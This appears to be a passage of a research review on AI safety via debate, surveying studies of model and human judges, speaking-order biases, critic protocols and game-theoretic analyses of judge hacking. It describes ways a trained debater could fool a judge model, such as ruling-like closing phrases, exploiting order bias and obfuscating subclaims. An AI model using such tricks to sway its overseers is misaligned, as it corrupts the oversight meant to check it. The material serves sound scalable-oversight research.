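Another way to compare human and model judges is to change how one side argues and see whether their judgments change in the same way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built debates from four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges read the debate but not the story. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a dinner party. High-heel marks in the carpet point to the thief, but a colonel in a baggy suit has pockets big enough to hide the necklace.

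For each story, language models wrote one plain debate and 16 altered versions in which one side used a rhetorical technique. That side might keep returning to a fact from its opening, add another supporting reason to lengthen its case, describe ordinary evidence in technical language, or rely on a logical fallacy. In some versions the side arguing for the truth used the technique, and in others its opponent did. The other side's speeches stayed the same.

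Before showing the altered debates to people, Liu and colleagues screened them with six models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. Each of 369 people then judged one of the 64 altered debates that passed or one of the four plain debates.

People chose the first speaker 66.9 percent of the time when that speaker used a technique and 49.7 percent when the opponent did. Half the difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the altered side, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own. Only 30 percent of the people who read an altered debate could say afterwards which side had used a technique. They chose that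 side 48 percent of the time, while the rest chose it 63 percent of the time.

In the plain debates, however, 70.8 percent of readers chose the first speaker, more than when the first speaker used a technique. Compared with the plain debates, the techniques seem to have helped only the second speaker. But only 72 people read a plain debate, so the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the difference could be due to chance.

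The 8.6-point shift shows that rhetoric selected for its effect on models also sways people, on average and in the same direction. Some of the models' weaknesses are therefore probably human weaknesses too. Comparing a judge model with people cannot expose a shared bias, because both give the same wrong verdict. To detect the mistake, verdicts must be checked against a known answer, such as the solution to the detective story.

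But the screening makes it impossible to tell how much the biases overlap. A technique that would have swayed people but none of the six models never reached the human judges. The human judges also didn't read the rejected debates. If those would have moved people by 8.6 points as well, the models' reactions did not predict human ones. And about five people read each altered debate, which is too few to identify the techniques that worked on a model but not on people. Those techniques matter most for judge hacking.

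The size of the models' shift is not comparable with the human one either, because the rule for keeping debates guaranteed much of it. In the verdicts listed in the paper's appendix, 97 of the 384 model verdicts on altered debates differed from the same model's verdict on the plain version, a shift of 25 points. The rule guaranteed at least 64 of those changes, or 17 points. The models also differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed its verdict on 4 of the 64 altered debates and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 24. Liu and colleagues had planned to test whether people and models judged differently, but they left that analysis out of the paper because they considered it less central.

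### Speaking order

The small open models in the study by Carro and colleagues strongly favoured whichever argument came first, though the order had nothing to do with the right answer. The two debaters wrote each round simultaneously, without seeing each other's latest speech, so the order was only how the speeches were arranged on the page. Each model judged every debate in both orders. With no belief in its prompt, Llama was right 83.3 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4 percent when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 percent.

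This explains much of the small models' apparent decline. Llama was right 74.4 percent of the time before the debates. Its accuracy rose after it read them in one order and fell much further after it read them in the other, and the published decline is the average of the two. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers found that judges favoured the second speaker in debates where that speaker could read and answer the first. The direction of the bias seems to depend on both the model and the format.

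The people in the detective study tended to favour the first speaker. They were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit went first and 41 percent when that debater went second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75 percent versus 32 percent.

The six models that screened those debates tended to favor the second speaker. Across all 68 debates, their published verdicts were right 43 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 63 percent when the accuser spoke second. Overall, the models sided with the first speaker in 40 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent for people.

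Liu and colleagues ran each story in only one order, so their results can't establish that people are biased towards the first speaker and models towards the last. The true accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two. The two stories in which the true accuser went first may simply have been easier for people and harder for models. Running each story in both orders would separate these explanations.

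Whatever the explanation, people and models disagreed about the same debates, which they read in the same order. In the diamond necklace story, 66 percent of the people who gave reasons for their verdict named the right culprit, compared with 34 percent of the model verdicts. In another story, about a missing briefcase, the figures were 29 percent for people and 56 percent for models. A debater trained on these models' verdicts would often have been rewarded for an argument that most people rejected.

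## How accurate weak model judges are before debaters train against them

Researchers can measure a judge model's accuracy without collecting human verdicts, as long as they know the correct answers. Most such studies use debaters that are prompted to debate but not trained to do so. In some, the debaters write several versions of each speech and a model picks the most persuasive one, a method called best-of-N sampling. Results from untrained debaters show how accurate a judge is before any debater has learned to exploit it.

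### Debates about a story the judge has not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known positive result. Only the debaters could read the QuALITY stories, the same information gap that Michael and colleagues used. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, and a program checked their quotations, as in Radhakrishnan's experiment.

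Each debater wrote 16 versions of every speech. GPT-4-Turbo read each version alongside a stock reply from the opponent and estimated the probability that the speaker's answer was correct. The version with the highest probability went into the debate. The judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, so it was as capable as the debaters but couldn't see the story. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

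| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5 percent when it could read the full story, so debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between judging with no information and judging with the text. The human results for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges and 47 questions. The human baseline of 60 percent, without debate or consultancy, comes from a different set of questions because people remember a story they have already judged.

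Much of the gain came from the quotations. The judge model did worse when debaters could argue but not quote than when they could only quote. Quotations also seem to have mattered to human judges, since the honest debater had chosen its evidence badly in 67 percent of the debates they got wrong.

Khan and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection, and gave each an Elo rating, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

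1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time. The rating depends only on who wins, which means that developers can compute it without an answer key. Higher-rated debaters gained more from being assigned the correct answer, and when two copies of the same debater met, the judge was more accurate if their rating was high. In consultancy the trend ran the other way, and more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

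The ratings came from model judges, and Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them. They had people judge debates by two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60. People were less accurate with these two than with the strongest debater, rated 141. But they were about as accurate with one weaker debater as with the other, although the gap between those two ratings was much larger than the gap between the top two.

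The benefit of debate disappeared when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On ten public benchmarks, GPT-4 was less accurate after reading a debate between copies of itself than when it answered alone, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Claude 2, a weaker judge, was no more accurate on tests of general knowledge after reading debates between GPT-4 debaters.

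### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied this second situation much more closely, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debate was about. In another five, nothing was hidden from the judge, and the questions covered school mathematics, formal logic, general knowledge, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth task used images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models served as judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

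Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The comparison with a judge answering alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain from debate | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

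Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative when judges see everything the debaters see, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Of the two, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and the other gained nothing measurable. GPT-3.5's gain would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for testing four judges. Debate helped most when the article was hidden from the judge, but every judge did better still when it read the article.

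The researchers read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. On the logic task, the judge's own faulty reasoning caused 11 of the 12 errors, often even though the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. On TruthfulQA, half of the 12 errors involved ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its answer.

Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made little difference to the judge's accuracy. Selecting the best of four versions of each speech seemed to make debaters more persuasive, but it didn't make the judge significantly more accurate. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict either had no effect or lowered accuracy. Stronger debaters raised accuracy on the hidden articles, though by less than in the experiments of Khan and colleagues. On the other tasks, debater strength made little difference.

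Kenton and colleagues suspect that models have had plenty of training in answering questions but very little in judging debates. George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller's GPT-3.5 judge gained from debate only after fine-tuning on the task, which is consistent with that explanation.

### Letting the debater choose its side

An ordinary consultant defends a wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always accepts the consultant's answer scores only 50 percent. In actual use, a model would normally argue for the answer it rates most likely to be correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested "open" versions, in which the consultant or one of the two debaters chooses which answer to argue for.

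Let r be the share of questions on which the model prefers the correct answer, a the judge's accuracy on those questions, and b its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is

r·a + (1 − r)·b

On the text tasks with nothing hidden, r was 0.84, so the judge that accepts everything (a = 1, b = 0) scores 84 percent instead of 50. It would still be useless for training because it rewards wrong answers as much as right ones.

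Open debate gave a much higher b than open consultancy and a slightly lower a. With r at 0.84, each point lost on a cancels more than five points gained on b, so the higher b has little effect on overall accuracy. On the hidden articles, open consultancy was more accurate overall. On the other tasks, the two formats were about equal for the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better with consultancy. A developer who wants to stop rewarding a model's mistakes might still prefer debate, because b measures how often the judge catches them.

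### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues went further in the same direction. In their format, one copy of a model proposes a solution and argues for it, and another copy, the critic, states whether it agrees. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. Unlike in the zero-sum game of 2018, both copies can win together, and the instructions tell them so. The critic therefore has no reason to attack a correct solution.

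The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, whose solutions could be checked with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The judge saw the full problem and solution. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

Because most solutions were correct, a judge could score well by accepting everything. The study therefore used macro-F1. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct acceptances and correct rejections, and FP and FN the numbers of false ones, then

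macro-F1 = ½ [ 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN) ]

If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is 75 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

The table lists the five pairings of debater and judge. The fourth column gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points out of 100. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some of its own checking, first in consultancy and then in debate.

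| Debaters / judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge (%) | Gain from debate | Judge checked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 → 31 |
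| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

The last two changes are not significant, though the study could have missed gains smaller than three to five points.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two pairings without an effect, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (gpt-oss) or only 0.7 points better (small Qwen). The judge must also check the critic's objection instead of weighing the critic's word against the proposer's.

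The task in one programming problem was to determine whether a tree with n nodes can have subtree sizes that add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge re-ran the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no fault and accepted the program. After the critic brought up the lower bound, the judge derived it again, tried a three-node input that neither debater had tested, and rejected the program.

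The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler problem. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for the input n = 0. The critic named this input but misreported the program's output. The judge replied, incorrectly, that the code had a special case for n = 0, and accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

The evidence for the two conditions is suggestive at best. Both held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the study cannot show what happens when only one holds. The checking rates come from a single model, Claude Opus, which labelled a sample of the verdicts on the programming problems, and no human has tested its labels yet. A more obvious explanation, that debate helps when the debater is better at checking solutions than at producing them, fails because this was true in all five pairings, including the two in which debate had no effect.

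In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's. Most of the gain therefore comes from the judge adopting the better-informed critic's opinion after some checking.

In these pairings, a judge that saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Leaving out the later speeches cut the estimated cost per puzzle from $1.55 to $0.76 with the Claude models and from $0.49 to $0.13 with Gemini, not counting the original solution. On the programming problems, using the extra computation for a second consultant made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

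### False acceptances and false rejections

Elasky and colleagues worry more about false acceptances than false rejections, because accepting a flawed solution rewards the model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. The table gives false acceptances and then false rejections, each as a percentage of all solutions.

| Debaters / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
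|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 14.9 / 3.2 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 11.4 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

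Compared with consultancy, debate cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairings and left false rejections low. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve. Adding the critique removed nearly all of those errors but slightly increased false acceptances. Whether debate makes a judge stricter or more lenient therefore depends on the judge's tendencies and on what debate is compared with.

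These percentages also make the remaining errors look small because they are shares of all solutions, not just the wrong ones. About 40 percent of the Opus solutions were wrong, and the judge wrongly accepted 18.5 percent of all solutions, so it accepted nearly half of the wrong ones even after a full debate. By the same calculation, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted a third of the wrong solutions and the Gemini judge a little over a fifth.

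Such counts are reliable only if the answer key is correct. In earlier experiments by the same team on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, debate seemed to raise the judge's false acceptance rate from 30 percent, when it saw only the solution, to 90 percent. The team traced this to unclear task descriptions and faulty tests. An automated review later flagged problems in 57 percent of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints, but its test expected nine entries for 1 to 10 January, so a judge that accepted a correct ten-entry solution would be marked wrong.

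### Why the studies disagree

Debaters can supply missing facts to a judge that lacks a text, and a program can confirm that their quotations are real. A judge that lacks reasoning ability already has the facts but may be unable to follow the argument. The logic errors that Kenton and colleagues found reflect this lack of reasoning ability. Debate helps such a judge only if checking an objection is easier than finding it, as in the tree problem, where a three-node example was enough.

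The judge's own knowledge also limits what debate can add. GPT-4-Turbo started at 48 percent accuracy on stories it had not read, so listening to a debate could hardly make it less accurate. A judge that already knows most of the answers, like the models in the study by Carro and colleagues, has more accuracy to lose.

Elasky and colleagues showed that the gain from debate depends heavily on how well the judge does in the baseline, consultancy. When they replaced the judge in their first pairing with the larger Qwen model, the same one that was debating, macro-F1 rose from 69.2 to 80.5 in consultancy but only from 83.3 to 83.7 in debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7.3 points, largely for the same reason. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which was not significant.

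The studies also measure the judge's unaided accuracy in different ways. In the 2024 experiments, the judge chose between two given answers. Elasky and colleagues measured separately how often the judge could solve a problem and how often it could correctly grade someone else's solution. Without help, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the puzzles but graded 76 percent of the solutions correctly. Almost any assistance would look impressive if judged against the 12.5 percent solving rate.

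### Limits of experiments without training

Elasky and colleagues suggest an audit before anyone uses debate to label answers. The developer takes a small sample of the intended questions, with known answers, and compares the critic's accuracy with the judge's accuracy when the judge sees only the proposed solutions. The developer also looks at whether the judge checks the critic's claims, and uses debate only if the critic has a real advantage and the judge can use it to reach better verdicts. This is a sensible precaution for labelling answers from a finished model, and it takes little effort. During training, the result may soon be out of date because the proposer and critic keep changing.

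Best-of-N sampling gives only a limited preview of those changes because it selects from speeches the model already writes. If a model produces a misleading trick once in 1,000 speeches, the trick has a 1.6 percent chance of appearing among 16 versions. Reinforcement learning could make the same trick routine if it wins debates. Khan and colleagues therefore tested only modest pressure on the judge when they found that accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters.

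Prompted debaters can also argue poorly for wrong answers. Developers had trained the models in Khan and colleagues' study partly to be honest, and the models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, which made the correct verdict easy for the judge. Training debaters to win would discourage such concessions, so judge accuracy measured before training may overestimate accuracy afterward. The critic models in Elasky and colleagues' study were not rewarded for misleading the judge either, and a judge that adopts such a critic's opinion could do badly once the critic is rewarded for winning.

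The theoretical case for debate concerns debaters that have finished training and can no longer improve by changing strategy. Kenton and colleagues say their results give little evidence about such debaters. They call for experiments that train debaters on the judge's verdicts and track whether the judge's accuracy and the debaters' skill at the task both rise. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2026.

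## What debaters converge to when the judge is a fixed model

A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout a training run, so Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, treat the judge as part of the game's rules rather than as a player. Replacing a human judge with a model changes those rules, and debaters that train for long enough will tend to learn whatever wins under the new rules.

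### Truth, human error and imitation error in one score

Take a debate in which A and B defend opposite answers. Let T be 1 if A is right and 0 if B is right. Let H(x) be the share of people who would rule for A after reading the transcript x, and let J(x) be the probability that the judge model gives to A. Then

J(x) = T + [H(x) − T] + [J(x) − H(x)]

The first bracket is human error and the second is imitation error. The equation is true by definition, since everything on the right except J(x) cancels, but it shows which terms the debaters can influence. Debater A earns J(x) and debater B earns 1 − J(x). Once they have taken their sides, T is constant, so their speeches can change only the two errors.

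If A is right, human error is zero or negative. A earns more by bringing readers closer to the truth, and B earns more by leading them away from it. This is the contest debate is supposed to create. But a speech that adds ten points to J(x) through imitation error earns as much as one that adds ten by informing people, so debaters learn whichever kind is easier to find. With an answer-key judge, human error and imitation error may partly cancel where people are wrong.

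When debaters choose their answers and the side with the right answer wins a share v of debates, the other side wins 1 − v. Being right therefore raises a debater's chance of winning by 2v − 1, which is 0.6 when v is 0.8 and 0 when v is 0.5. Debate training can teach a model to answer correctly only through this difference.

### The honest equilibrium of the 2018 proposal

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only their own. Irving and colleagues hope that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the debate game. The rules allow lying, but it gives a debater no advantage because the opponent can win by exposing it.

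What debaters converge to depends on the judge as much as on the debaters, because a refutation helps a debater only if it changes the verdict. The judge must accept that one exposed flaw can settle a debate, even when the debater who made the flawed claim has also made an emotionally convincing point. Irving and colleagues expect that people may find this unnatural and need explicit instructions. The judge must also be able to check the last step of the argument. In a debate of 100 statements, a person might understand only three at a time, which is enough in theory but may lead to more mistakes in practice.

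Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. They don't know whether people are above that threshold. A judge model would have to be above it too, and evidence that people are would not show that the model is.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it. A judge could therefore reach the correct verdict and still come away with an interpretation that the debater chose.

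### A game with one trick

In an invented game, debater A is right, and each debater can either present evidence (E) or use a pattern that sways only the judge model (Q), such as a closing line worded like a ruling. Space is limited, so using the pattern leaves less room for evidence. The debaters choose at the same time. The table gives the chance that each judge rules for A, followed by the two errors of the model's score.

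| A / B | People | Model | Human error | Imitation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E / E | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0 |
| E / Q | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Q / E | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.40 | +0.35 |
| Q / Q | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

With people as judges, A is more likely to win by using evidence, whether B uses it (0.80 against 0.60) or not (0.90 against 0.75). Evidence also helps B, lowering A's chance of winning from 0.90 to 0.80 if A uses evidence and from 0.75 to 0.60 if A doesn't. The only equilibrium is for both to use evidence, and people then rule for the right side 80 percent of the time.

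With the model as judge, all four comparisons reverse. A prefers the pattern whether B uses evidence (0.95 against 0.80) or the pattern (0.50 against 0.30). B also prefers the pattern, since it lowers A's chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.30 if A uses evidence, and from 0.95 to 0.50 if A uses the pattern. Both debaters end up using it, and the verdict doesn't depend on who is right, so training gives them no reason to prefer correct answers.

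A developer who compared the two judges before training, on debates in which both sides used evidence, would have found perfect agreement, because the imitation error affected only debates that nobody had yet produced. B also has more to gain than A from discovering the pattern. When both sides start out using evidence, the switch gains B 50 points and A 15.

People who read the final debates would still side with A 75 percent of the time. The transcripts therefore contain enough evidence to favour the right answer, but the judge model's score no longer reflects that evidence.

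### When exposing the trick pays

Each debater now has a third option, X, which is to present evidence and expose the trick. The table shows the model's chance of ruling for A, with A's choice in the rows and B's in the columns.

| | B: E | B: Q | B: X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: E** | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| **A: Q** | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **A: X** | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

When both debaters use the pattern, either gains by switching to X. A's chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.85 if A switches and falls to 0.20 if B does. Once both use X, neither gains by switching, even though the judge still has its weakness. A's chance would fall from 0.78 to 0.76 if A switched to plain evidence, or to 0.20 if A switched to the pattern. It would rise to 0.80 if B switched to plain evidence, or to 0.85 if B switched to the pattern. This is the only equilibrium, and being right is worth 0.56 there,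 almost as much as the 0.60 it was worth when both used evidence.

A debater can only rebut a trick that it recognises. Self-play helps because a model can usually recognise a trick written by a copy of itself. But reinforcement learning can reward a phrase that neither copy could identify as the reason for winning.

The judge must also respond to the explanation. A debater can show that a quotation is false or that a calculation skips a step. But if the judge favours whoever speaks last, the opponent has no false claim to refute and can only ask the judge to disregard the order, which may not work.

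Finally, exposing the pattern has to work better than using it in return. Suppose that exposure raises A's chance against the pattern only from 0.30 to 0.45, and that when B exposes A's use of it, A is left at 0.55. Each debater then does better by exposing the pattern than by answering with plain evidence, but better still by using the pattern in return, which puts A's chance at 0.50. Both go back to the pattern, as they would if X were unavailable.

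Irving and colleagues rely on a similar defence against manipulation of a human judge. They want statements short enough that a manipulation would need several of them, which gives the opponent time to point it out. Short statements don't protect a judge model with a weakness that a single phrase can trigger.

### What happens with an ideal judge and limited time

Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the answers that win at equilibrium are correct, or within a stated distance of correct. They study a simplified version in which the world is a list of features and the correct answer is the value of some function of them. The debaters take turns revealing features, and they cannot lie about them because the judge could check. The judge starts from accurate prior beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, but ignores that the debaters selected the evidence.

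If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on no more than N, the debate promotes the truth, since either side can reveal everything relevant by itself. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as possible. For example, suppose the answer is "yes" only if every feature on a long list is present. To prove a "yes", an honest debater must reveal all of them, while the opponent can talk about something else until time runs out.

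The debate can also fail by leaving the judge undecided. If the answer depends on whether an even or an odd number of features are present, a judge who knows all but one of them may still give each answer a 50% chance. Kovařík and Carey also construct questions in which one debater raises an unlikely problem and the other must spend a turn explaining why it doesn't apply. In all of these cases the judge reasons correctly about what it has seen, so removing its biases would not prevent the failures.

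They propose checking for error without an answer key by having the debaters argue in the opposite order and measuring how much the result changes. In their model, a gap of δ between the judge's final beliefs under the two orders means an error of at least δ/2. The 2018 pixel experiment allows a rough test, because Irving and colleagues published separate results for each order. The last column is the average share of images on which the honest debater lost.

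| Game | Honest wins, moving first (%) | Honest wins, moving second (%) | Gap (points) | Honest loses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, liar uncommitted | 51.0 | 68.4 | 17.4 | 40.3 |
| 6 pixels, liar uncommitted | 67.4 | 81.5 | 14.1 | 25.6 |
| 4 pixels, liar committed | 83.8 | 86.7 | 2.9 | 14.8 |
| 6 pixels, liar committed | 87.4 | 90.4 | 3.0 | 11.1 |

Error rates were high when the gap was large. But the honest debater still lost more than a tenth of the games in which order hardly mattered, so a small gap is weak evidence that a debate is working. In the invented game, if both debaters used the pattern, swapping their places would have no effect, but the verdict would still be worthless.

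Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to later research, but one of their special cases shows why the type of bias matters. When the pieces of evidence are independent, the judge's final belief, written as the logarithm of the odds, is

prior + strongest evidence for − strongest evidence against

A bias in the judge's prior shifts the final odds by the same factor whatever the debaters say, so training the debaters cannot make it worse. If the correct final odds are 4 to 1 and the bias lowers them by a factor of three, the judge ends at 57 percent instead of 80. A judge that gives particular arguments the wrong weight is more vulnerable, because each debater will look for the arguments it overweights most.

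### What newer protocols ask of the judge

Later theoretical work changes the rules of debate so that honest debaters need less computing power, but makes strong assumptions about the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one debater writes out a complete chain of reasoning, the other names a step it considers faulty, and the judge examines only that step. An algorithm runs the debate and consults human judgment through an oracle, a black box that answers any question put to it. The oracle's answers define what is correct, so the setup assumes no human error.

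A second version allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose A is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study as flawed. A must predict what share of human raters would call the study flawed, for example three quarters. If B objects, the algorithm collects ratings and rules against A when the prediction is too far off. This version guarantees the right side only a three-fifths chance of winning, but repeating the debate can raise that chance.

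This version requires that small changes in human answers have a limited effect on the conclusion. If two oracles never differ by more than ε in their probability of answering "yes", the probability of the final conclusion must change by less than K × ε, where K is a constant. The condition also determines how closely a replacement for the human oracle must match people. If K = 5 and a judge model is always within two percentage points of people, using the model changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ten points. The match must hold on every possible question, because ε is the largest difference over all of them. In the invented game, ε would be 0.6, even though the model and people agreed perfectly on ordinary debates.

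The number of ratings does not grow with the length of the argument, but for K = 1 the published formula, using natural logarithms, gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A judge model could produce that many, but they would measure the model's probability of saying "yes" instead of people's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the ratings during training to come from people. They concede that the oracle will probably be flawed in practice, partly because developers train models to approximate human judgments from limited samples. One of their open problems is whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong on some questions.

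*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but cannot find it. In the paper's protocol, Alice proposes the subclaims and Bob only assigns probabilities to them. Alice must then say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she has no reliable way to beat Bob's estimates.

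An honest Alice needs an argument whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. A conclusion that requires 20 independent subclaims has an 82 percent chance of being true if each subclaim has a 99 percent chance, but only a 36 percent chance if each has a 95 percent chance. The protocol rejects arguments this delicate, including some that are correct. An earlier preprint's definition of this requirement made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later corrected the error. Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice without the requirement, but it protects against imprecise probabilities. The human answers at the end of the debate still define the truth.

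Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for mistakes by the person doing the checking. In their setting, one model makes a claim and has no opponent. Each check must have a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim, whatever the model says. For example, an organiser can test a conference schedule by picking one of its 20 requirements at random and checking it against fixed records. The model cannot influence which requirement is picked. If the organiser makes no mistakes, a schedule that breaks a requirement passes each check at most 95 percent of the time, so its chance of passing 59 independent checks is below 5 percent.

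Zhang and colleagues would accept a language model as the checker only if it came with the same guarantee against every possible strategy. Average accuracy is not enough because it can hide a systematic failure that the other model learns to use. Nobody has such a guarantee for a general-purpose judge model reading free-form debates.

### Random errors and systematic errors

An error that occurs at random every time the judge rules does not change what debaters should do. Suppose that a judge reverses its ruling with probability r, regardless of what anyone said. A's chance of winning becomes

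(1 − 2r) × J(x) + r

If each verdict is flipped at random with probability r, the better speech is still better as long as r is below one half. With r = 0.1, an 80 percent chance of winning becomes 74 percent, and every difference in win probability between strategies shrinks by a fifth. More verdicts are needed in training to detect these differences, but the equilibrium stays the same.

A systematic error by the judge favours some speeches over others and can reverse their ranking, as the pattern did in the invented game. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that such errors could allow dishonest debaters to win. Voudouris and colleagues also stress worst-case performance over all the claims a debater could reach, whereas experiments with assigned statements, such as those of Carro and colleagues, measure only average performance.

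A judge's error can look random in a test, but a debater can still learn to exploit it if the judge repeats it every time it sees the same transcript. The pixel judge, for example, gave the same answer every time it saw the same pixels, so a liar who found a misleading set could use it again.

Averaging several rulings by one model, as Kenton and colleagues did, removes only the part that changes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for panels. If each of K judges errs with probability e, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

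e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If the judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging nine judges cuts the variance to a ninth of a single judge's. With ρ = 0.5, the variance is still five ninths of a single judge's, and with ρ = 1, the extra judges don't reduce it at all. Juries can therefore help against judge hacking only to the extent that their members have different weaknesses.

Different models can make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined high-confidence mistakes that Jev, the specialised single-step judge, made when grading answers against a list of criteria. On 82 of 83 such mistakes, the median verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, since a wrong key would also produce this agreement. The result does not show how often the models share mistakes overall,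 because the sample contained only Jev's confident errors.

People make systematic errors too. In one detective story used by Liu and colleagues, 13 readers based their verdict mainly on who had the opportunity to commit the crime, and only 2 of them chose the right culprit. The group is small, but if the pattern is real, a debater could gain an advantage by turning the discussion towards opportunity.

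### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

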